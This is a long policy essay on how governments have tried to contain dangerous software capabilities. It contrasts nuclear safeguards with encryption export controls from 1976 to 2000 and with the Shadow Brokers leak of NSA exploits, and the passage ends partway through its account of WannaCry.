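# Controlling the spread of dangerous capabilities that exist mainly as software

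## Why software capabilities are hard to contain, and what can still be controlled

Governments learned most of what they know about keeping dangerous technology from spreading by controlling physical things such as uranium, missile parts and the ingredients of nerve gas. But some dangerous technology has almost no physical component. A *software capability* is an ability to do something consequential that its holders keep mainly as code or data, such as a program that breaks into computers, an encryption method that spy agencies cannot break, or a trained AI model. Anyone with the file has most of the ability and can make more copies. Since the 1970s, governments and companies have tried to slow the spread of such files with export rules, secrecy, contracts, sanctions and police raids, with very uneven results.

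Hacking tools begin with a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's maker did not intend. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a *patch* is an update that removes it. When the maker does not yet know about the flaw, no patch exists, and security researchers call the flaw a *zero-day* because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

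An AI model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. A large model has billions of them, stored as files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Developers of *open-weight* models let anyone download the weights, while developers of *closed* models keep them and sell access over the internet, so every request passes through machines they control.

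The word "licence" has two meanings in this field. An *export licence* is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign person or country, or to give them access to it. A *software licence* is a contract that sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its code or model. A government can prosecute someone who breaks export rules, whereas a developer can sue someone who breaks a software licence if it finds out who did it.

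### What uranium has and a file lacks

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for containing a technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, credits a robust nonproliferation regime with limiting nuclear weapons to nine states. The regime works by controlling material. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which takes banks of centrifuges to make, or plutonium, which takes a reactor to produce and a plant to extract from the spent fuel. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* points out that few states could do either on an industrial scale.

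Inspectors can count nuclear material because it is scarce and has weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counts it in "significant quantities". The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines one significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. People commonly take a significant quantity to mean enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb, an explanation from Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026).

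Meeting that goal takes a lot of inspection and monitoring. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The following year, it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

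The counting of nuclear material can fail. Iran has not let inspectors back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and in November 2026 the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Even so, the amount of unaccounted-for uranium can be estimated. Shafaq News, citing a confidential IAEA report, puts it at 440.9 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with the agency's warning that it would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

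An enrichment plant has to repeat its work for every kilogram of uranium, while the thousandth copy of a program costs as little as the second. Software also isn't used up the way uranium in a bomb is, so one exploit can be used against any number of computers, and one set of model weights can serve any number of users. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for months.

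Copies are also easy to hide. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes the episode and doubts that AI will offer an equivalent. The weights of a large model fit on a few disk drives, and many hacking tools would fit in an email. No one can recall a file, either. Inspectors can weigh the uranium a state ships abroad, but a company that says it has deleted a program can't prove that no copies remain by showing an empty disk.

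AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. The Bulletin article adds the difficulty that AI lacks the sharp division between civil and military programmes that nuclear technology has. Exploits lack it too, because the code a hired tester uses to prove that a bank's network is weak may be the same code a thief uses to break in.

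Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and scarcity does not fully explain why. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that the great majority of states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building them. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to contain software, because it suggests that willingness matters as well as access. But nuclear restraint depended on fewer than two hundred governments, all easy to identify and locate and all with something to lose, whereas anyone who has downloaded a program can decide to misuse it.

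### Four remaining frictions

Someone who has a copy of a file still faces four obstacles to doing harm with it. These obstacles matter to different degrees for exploits and for AI models.

An exploit stops working on a machine once the user installs the patch, no matter how many copies of the exploit exist. Each attack gives defenders a chance to discover the flaw and patch it sooner, so a spy agency with a good zero-day has a reason to use it sparingly. Phones and browsers mostly update themselves, but hospitals and factories may run equipment for years without updating it, for fear of disrupting it, so old exploits can keep working there. By contrast, no patch can remove an ability from a model once someone else has a copy of its weights, although the ability becomes less useful as its targets improve their defenses.

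Users need skill to pick a target, make the exploit work against it, and find whatever is worth stealing once inside. This barrier is weakest when a seller packages the skill with the code, and a capable AI model also comes with skill built in.

Operations that use these capabilities need servers, and criminal ones also need a way to get paid. Servers and payment services are *chokepoints*, scarce inputs or intermediaries that users of a capability must rely on. A hosting company can close an account, and a currency exchange can freeze a payment. These measures hardly affect an intelligence service, which can run its own servers and usually wants secrets rather than money.

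Large AI models need computing power, above all for training. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but a poor match for it. A single Taiwanese company dominates their production, but reports describe large-scale smuggling into China, and better algorithms can deliver the same performance with less hardware. On this view, chip controls can only delay the spread of capabilities. The need for computing power is also a smaller barrier for someone who downloads finished weights, because they pay only to run the model, not to train it. Some models run on hardware their users own, and Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that outsiders then lose the chance to detect misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what the model is for.

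### Where a control can act

A *lever* is any measure that can reduce the spread of a capability or the harm people do with it. Each lever acts at one of four places.

Before the first copy leaves, the holder can guard the file, decline to publish it, or give it to selected users first. Holding back creates an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which defenders can prepare. These measures keep the number of holders lower than any other kind of control does, but a single leak can undo years of care.

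The tools for controlling transfers of software are mostly legal ones, such as export licences and software licences, but they also include *watermarks*, marks in a copy that let someone identify its origin later. Licences restrain only people who comply with them, so they don't stop thieves, though a watermark may still help to show whose copy was stolen.

At the point of use, the developer of a closed model can screen customers and refuse requests, and the police can go after servers and payments. The threat of prosecution or sanctions also deters people who already have the capability and are deciding what to do with it.

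Defenders can protect targets by installing patches, keeping backups and retiring old machines. The great advantage of these measures is that nobody needs to know who has the dangerous software. However, the people under attack have to pay for them, and some can't afford to.

A simple multiplication shows how the levers relate:

*expected damage = holders × share of holders able and willing to misuse the capability × share of targets still vulnerable × damage per successful attack*

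This formula shows which term a given measure is supposed to shrink. It is not a prediction, and in the form given here it assumes that each misuser makes one attempt on a randomly chosen target. In an invented example, an exploit has 1,000 holders, 5 per cent of whom would misuse it. Four in five targets are vulnerable, and each successful attack costs the victim $100,000.

| Situation | Holders | Able and willing | Targets vulnerable | Successful attacks | Damage |
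|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 40 | $4.0 million |
| Half the holders lose access, misusers in proportion | 500 | 5% | 80% | 20 | $2.0 million |
| Half the holders lose access, nearly all of them honest | 500 | 9% | 80% | 36 | $3.6 million |
| Most targets install a patch | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 | $1.0 million |
| The only available fix is a poor one | 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 35 | $3.5 million |

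Because the terms multiply, the measure that cuts its term by the larger proportion reduces damage more. Halving the number of holders halves the damage if misusers lose access at the same rate as everyone else, and patching does better than that once it brings the vulnerable share below 40 per cent. But restrictions tend to exclude the people who obey them. If only 5 of the 50 misusers lose access, patching does better once the vulnerable share falls below 72 per cent, which is much easier to achieve. Patching also remains more effective after a leak. With 10,000 holders and the same share of misusers, damage rises to $40 million without patching and $10 million with it. Where the only fix is a poor one, a restriction that really does exclude misusers reduces damage more.

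Real attackers scan for unpatched machines instead of choosing targets at random, so a fall in the vulnerable share from 80 to 20 per cent may spare far fewer victims than the table implies. A patch can also reveal the flaw to anyone who studies what it changed, so more people can exploit it just when those who are slow to update are most exposed. An average damage figure obscures the fact that a single attack on a hospital or a power company may outweigh all the others.

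### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Much therefore depends on whether a good fix exists. The same question recurs in the debate about publishing dangerous knowledge, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to clarify in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. The AI company OpenAI held back its larger versions in 2019 because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious actors would build their own model anyway and that defenders had to be able to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published the result to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether arguments that hold for software flaws also hold for AI.

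Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, by finding it themselves or hearing it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". Their second question is whether attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Who falls into the zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had just missed it, ready-made code helps weaker ones, and model weights help those who could not have paid for the training. The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a fix, whether an effective fix is possible, and what it costs to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

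Under this scheme, the case for disclosure is strong for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers limited protection. The case is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. The case is weaker still for uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design is very useful for making a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a bunker to withstand one.

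Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI stands in for people and so interferes with social arrangements. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Automatic detection helped less than its advocates hoped, because attackers can train a system to evade the detector, and catching fake voices might mean monitoring everyone's calls. Publication also gives little to the large technology companies that would have to build many of the defences, since their own researchers could probably have reached the same insight unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than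 publishing software flaws would.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is a framework with well-chosen examples, and it includes no measurement of how often attackers learn anything from papers. As they acknowledge, it also leaves out every benefit of openness other than security. A bigger complication is that, since 2020, AI models have become able to find and exploit software flaws, and such a model fits both sides of their contrast. Each flaw it finds can be patched, which favours defenders. But the model can keep finding flaws, and it may do so faster than maintainers can fix them. Which effect is larger depends on the speed of patching, and cannot be determined from the framework.

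Counterfactual possession is also central to what people in AI policy call *marginal risk*: the risk that a release adds to what anyone can already do with what is available. A model that repeats the contents of a public library adds little, however alarming its answers sound. The idea is sound but easy to abuse. If ten developers in turn release models, each slightly more capable than the last, every one of them can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, even though together they have greatly increased what anyone can do. Shevlane and Dafoe would have each researcher ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", rather than argue that another group will soon publish the same thing.

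### Four questions for the record

Direct evidence about controls on AI is still thin. In *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) called the risks of AI proliferation "relatively underexplored" and announced a project to test, among other things, whether existing nonproliferation and export-control frameworks suit the technology. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) found that policy still lagged behind the spread of open-source AI to malicious groups. Encryption and hacking tools have a longer history, and the same four questions apply to it.

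Judging a control requires asking what it delayed and for how long, whom it excluded, whether investigators could trace misuse to a particular copy or person, and how it burdened honest users. The delay is the hardest to assess, because nobody can observe the same years without the control, and a capability that failed to spread may have been one that few people wanted. A rule that shuts out casual criminals but not foreign intelligence services may be worth having, but only if casual criminals were a large part of the problem. If investigators could not trace misuse, contracts and threats of punishment were hard to enforce. The burden on honest users includes legal fees and lost sales, which appear in accounts, but much of it is unrecorded because it falls on people who went without a tool they would have used well, or who made do with weaker protection and never learned that something better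 existed.

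## Encryption: export licences for mathematics and code, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law long classed it as a munition, and until 2000 companies generally needed the government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad. An encrypted message does no harm itself, but American intelligence agencies depended on reading other countries' messages. Officials feared that the agencies might no longer be able to read the messages of foreign ministries and smuggling rings that adopted good encryption.

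Export controls on encryption were hard to design because banks and spies need the same protection. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau point out that a system good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message. Their history is detailed but not neutral, since Diffie had helped invent the cryptography in question and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with customers abroad.

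### From military secret to published mathematics

For some decades after the Second World War, governments were almost the only buyers of encryption equipment, so restricting its export cost American business little. In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published "New Directions in Cryptography", which explained public-key cryptography, as van Oorschot recounts in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a key over a channel they trusted. Diffie and Hellman showed how two strangers could communicate securely over a line that others were tapping. The following year the American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public standard for protecting its own unclassified data.

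The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not welcome competition from academic cryptographers. One of its employees unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The Stanford researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested. The NSA also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing cryptographic research. According to Diffie and Landau, the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion.

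The government could no longer control the mathematics, but few people could turn a mathematical paper into a program they would trust with their secrets. Most would use whatever encryption came with the software they bought. In the 1980s and 1990s, much of that software came from American companies, which officials could pressure through export law.

### How the licence worked

The State Department kept the Munitions List, for weapons, while the Commerce Department kept a separate list of goods with both civil and military uses. Until 1983 every cryptographic product was on the Munitions List, and each export needed its own licence, for which the company had to name the product and the foreign customer. State Department officials took advice from the NSA and had no deadline. They could refuse a licence on national-interest grounds alone, without considering whether the customer could buy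 an equivalent elsewhere, and no judge could review their decision. Commerce Department officials had 120 days to decide and had to consider foreign suppliers, and an exporter could challenge their decision before a judge. *Export Controls* (1996), the chapter on the rules in the National Research Council's study, sets out these differences, which explain why companies worked so hard to get their products moved to the Commerce list.

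Diffie and Landau add that approval could take weeks or months, longer than many customers allowed for buying an entire computer system. Companies that sold through dealers often couldn't name the final customer.

Officials made exceptions to the export controls. Banks could get strong encryption for money transactions, because the government wanted the financial system to be secure, and foreign branches of American firms could usually get a licence. The rules also exempted products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering, but most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for confirming who is logging in, removed all its encryption code for fear of breaking the rules. This made the program less useful for the permitted purpose of checking identity.

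The most important exception came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used one of two approved encryption methods with a key of no more than 40 bits. The public-key system that two computers used to agree on that key was limited to 512 bits. To prove compliance, a company encrypted test data with a key supplied by the State Department and sent back the result. The National Research Council's committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

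The State Department and the NSA even claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where a user could add it. The published regulations did not mention sockets. Companies disliked this but generally complied.

### What a 40-bit key was worth

A key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. Someone who intercepts a message can try every possible key until one produces readable text. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each added bit doubles that number, so trying every 56-bit key, the length DES uses, takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as much work. Keys for public-key encryption must be longer to be equally strong, because attackers have faster methods than trying every key.

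In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. The message was an order sent to the browser company Netscape under an invented name and address. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, and found the key after eight days, having tried a little over half the possibilities. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested more than 830,000 keys a second.

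The next target was DES. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours using a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000 and tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. The table gives the time each machine would need to try every key, assuming that its speed does not depend on the encryption method. On average, a search finds the key after trying half of the possible keys.

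| Key length | Possible keys | 1996 graphics computer | 1998 purpose-built machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

If the student's computer had spent three years doing nothing but searching for keys, it would have found about 140, at a hardware cost of roughly $600 each. That cost might be high enough to protect a credit card number, but not a company's plans for a new product.

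Even 40-bit encryption was a nuisance for the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few others are encrypted, but if a few per cent of the world's traffic were encrypted, even weakly, the agency would have trouble choosing what to keep. The 1998 machine could have broken only about 14,000 40-bit messages a day.

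### Weak encryption by default

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they expected to lose access to foreign communications in the long run. They wanted export controls to delay the loss and to influence what companies built in the meantime. Critics often judged the controls instead by whether a determined foreigner could get strong encryption, which was plainly possible.

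By that standard the controls had some effect. The committee concluded that they "had a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies made over half of the world's sales in information technology. Few foreign firms offered encryption as part of a general-purpose program, and a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no such foreign software. Separate encryption programs were easy to find on the internet, but they were less convenient and fewer people used them. Companies, the main buyers, seldom trusted software that no established firm supported.

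The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser that could use 128-bit keys, but limited the downloadable version to 40 bits because foreigners could get it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one if they knew about it and took the trouble. Companies could have made two versions of every product, but supporting both would have been expensive, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the inferior one. Diffie and Landau believe that officials came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one.

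It is harder to say how much of the delay the rules caused. The committee pointed out that Americans, who could use any encryption they liked, hardly used it either, so lack of interest may explain much of the low use abroad. The rules did not keep encryption from the government's most capable adversaries, since major powers designed their own systems and some of its most important targets already used encryption that it could not break. They most affected small companies, poorer governments and ordinary people, who had to take what the market offered. That had some use for an intelligence service, since poorer governments also send secret messages.

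Export rules left legitimate users with weaker protection. One multinational told the committee that intruders had broken into its customer-support office in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the rules had made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It combined well-known methods with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The licensing system handled this kind of case worst, because a free program had no sales contract and no customer to name on an application. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year before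 prosecutors dropped the case without explanation.

Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily convert back into a computer file. Anyone could buy the book, post it abroad and have a working program after some tedious scanning, yet the government never challenged its publication. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book contributed to the end of the case against Zimmermann.

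When the Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing from the State Department in December 1996, its regulations exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. The department reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The transfer changed less than companies had hoped, because the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too.

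In 1993 the government had proposed a more permanent solution called Clipper, an 80-bit replacement for DES with a built-in way for officials to obtain the keys, but few people adopted it. From 1997 companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop systems that let an authorised party recover the keys. In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key, officials dropped that condition and eased exports of 56-bit products generally, but by then many customers wanted 128 bits.

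### What the courts decided about code as speech

The American court record on encryption controls is mixed. It leaves the government more room to regulate code than people imply when they say, as they often do, that the courts struck down the controls because code is speech.

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not *one-way hash functions*, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Snuffle converted a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction made no sense. Bernstein left the hash function out of his code, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it and a description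 in plain English. It later dropped its objection to the paper.

Bernstein sued in February 1995. The Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel became the first to hold that source code counted as speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. By then the government was moving the licensing of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules too. He won again in August 1997, but Patel suspended her order while the government appealed.

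In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the trial judge by two votes to one. The majority opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), compares a cryptographer's use of source code to a mathematician's use of equations. The majority objected to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific guidance in the rules. The 90-day limit for deciding an application did not apply if officials referred it to the president, and applicants who were refused a licence could not appeal to a court.

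The majority stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they took no position on *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. They also did not decide how strictly courts should examine a better-drafted rule. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work, but did not think he could challenge the whole licensing system.

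Nelson's objection is strong, since few people who download an encryption program want to read it. But the majority had a good answer to the government's version of it. If a text lost protection whenever it had a practical function, officials could require permission for a great deal of scientific writing.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed the regulations before they could, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer said that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules against researchers like Bernstein. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement, without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. In a statement titled *Crypto Case on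 Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), Bernstein said he hoped the government would keep its promises and leave him alone.

The other case produced an appeals ruling that was never withdrawn. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. The trial judge sided with the government, ruling that encryption code was functional and not expressive enough for First Amendment protection.

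In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed that test. It told the lower court to examine the new regulations first, including whether Junger could challenge them as a whole.

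So neither appeals court gave a lasting answer on whether a government may require a licence to publish a working program it considers dangerous, the most important question for containing software. The Supreme Court never heard either case, but the risk of losing there gave the government a reason to compromise.

### Whether foreigners filled the gap

If foreign companies could supply equally good encryption, American export rules would cost American companies sales without keeping anyone's messages readable. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed the foreign supply. The researchers, from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. The largest producers were Britain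 and Germany. The researchers also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in at least 67 countries.

At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used what the team called strong encryption, which excluded ordinary 56-bit DES. The team judged foreign and American products comparable in average quality.

These figures show that foreign products were available, but give little indication of how many people used them. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. The team gathered its additions in three weeks, mostly through web searches. Some of the products may also have been insecure. The National Research Council's committee had earlier read brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found alarming weaknesses, such as a British product that accepted a single-character key. The committee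 did not think that American products were necessarily better.

The success of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is a better sign of substitution. German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers, and Brokat sold it to them. A US government advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, said that Brokat had half of the European internet-banking market within four years, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Customers who came for the encryption also bought the rest of their banking software from Brokat.

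Other foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and "no backdoors". JCP, in Britain, told customers that amateurs had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours, evidently a reference to the 1998 search. Expertise in encryption was also international by then. When the American government asked for designs to replace DES, ten of the fifteen candidates came from abroad, and in 2000 it chose a Belgian one.

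### The liberalisation of January 2000

Companies had pressed for change for years, and by 1999 they had considerable support in Congress. A bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees. In September, before the full House could vote on it, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the regulations itself. The new policy met most of the industry's demands but left officials free to tighten the rules later without asking Congress.

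Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length largely stopped mattering. A company could sell widely available "retail" products to most customers abroad after a single government review, and could start shipping if it heard nothing within thirty days. People who published open source code on the web only had to notify the government, and American rules later left published AI weights outside export licensing too. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls that remained: review of products before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Products for protecting large communications networks did not qualify as retail, which makes sense given that national networks were the NSA's main targets.

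In 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinate export controls, to restrict exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member could decide how to apply the agreement. European governments were also learning about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, and they had little wish to keep their own companies' encryption weak. In June 2000 the European Union dropped controls on exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed in July.

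Diffie and Landau, two critics of the policy, argue that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The policy lasted because for most of that time few civilians wanted encryption and only a handful of companies made it. The internet then created millions of customers who needed encryption to shop and bank online. Open-source software was even harder to control, because programmers abroad could add encryption to a system that had left the United States without it. The government also wanted to buy ordinary commercial products for its own offices, but its export rules discouraged companies from making them secure enough.

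### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Engineers built the weak export modes into browsers and web servers in the 1990s so that American and foreign systems could communicate. After 2000 nobody needed those modes, but many programs still supported them. In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced a flaw called FREAK that let an attacker force some connections to use 512-bit export-grade keys, even when both sides supported much stronger ones. By then someone renting cloud computers could break such a key within hours.

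At the time of the announcement, 36.7 per cent of websites with browser-trusted certificates, including the NSA's public website, still accepted the export-grade keys. A related flaw, Logjam, followed in May and affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains. These sites were vulnerable but had not necessarily been attacked, and a visitor with an unaffected browser was safe from FREAK even on a vulnerable site. Browser makers and website operators had to spend part of 2015 removing a weakness that engineers had added to satisfy an export rule the government had abandoned fifteen years earlier.

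## The Shadow Brokers leak: stolen NSA hacking tools and the attacks that followed

The NSA spent the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. It also collected exploits, which let it break into foreign computers and read messages before their owners encrypted them. These tools were also files, and the agency relied on secrecy to keep them from spreading. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of them. Within eleven weeks of the most serious release, hackers had used one of the tools, EternalBlue, in two of the costliest cyberattacks on record. The American government later attributed the attacks to North Korean and Russian hackers.

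### How EternalBlue became public

EternalBlue breaks into computers that run Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it for about five years, according to Washington Post reporting that IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* summarises. One former official called the intelligence it yielded "unreal". Another described the danger that a target would notice the exploit and turn it on the United States, leaving the whole Defense Department vulnerable.

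The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they posted tools for breaking into firewalls and offered to auction others. Security researchers attributed the tools to the Equation Group, their name for a group widely believed to be a branch of the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. American courts later jailed a contractor and an employee who had taken secret NSA material home, but prosecutors never charged either with passing it on.

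In January 2017 the group offered a set of Windows tools for sale and published screenshots as proof. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, points out that the set included EternalBlue, so from then on the NSA had to assume that the tool could become public at any time. Microsoft cancelled its monthly security update in February, and on 14 March it patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, without saying who had reported it. According to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, the Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft.

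It is unclear how long the agency waited. The national-security blog emptywheel (2017) counted 96 days between the January announcement and the leak, and the patch came about two-thirds of the way through. If the NSA suspected in August 2016 that its Windows tools were gone too, it had seven months to get the flaw fixed.

The Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools on Good Friday, 14 April. Researchers at first took many of them for working zero-days, and *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported the alarm. Late that night Microsoft announced that it had already patched the flaws, and the next day Fortune (2017) called the release a "dud". That was true for anyone who had installed the March update, but within weeks intruders had put DoublePulsar, a back door from the same leak, on more than 200,000 computers.

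| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins | 105 |

### What the two attacks did

WannaCry was *ransomware*, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. It was also a *worm*, meaning it spread from one computer to the next without anyone opening an attachment. It infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries, including machines at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, the carmaker Renault and the delivery company FedEx. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services. The National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

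Estimates of WannaCry's total cost run as high as $4 billion, but the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms. On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed an unregistered web address in the program. He limited the damage by registering it, which stopped the worm from spreading to most new victims.

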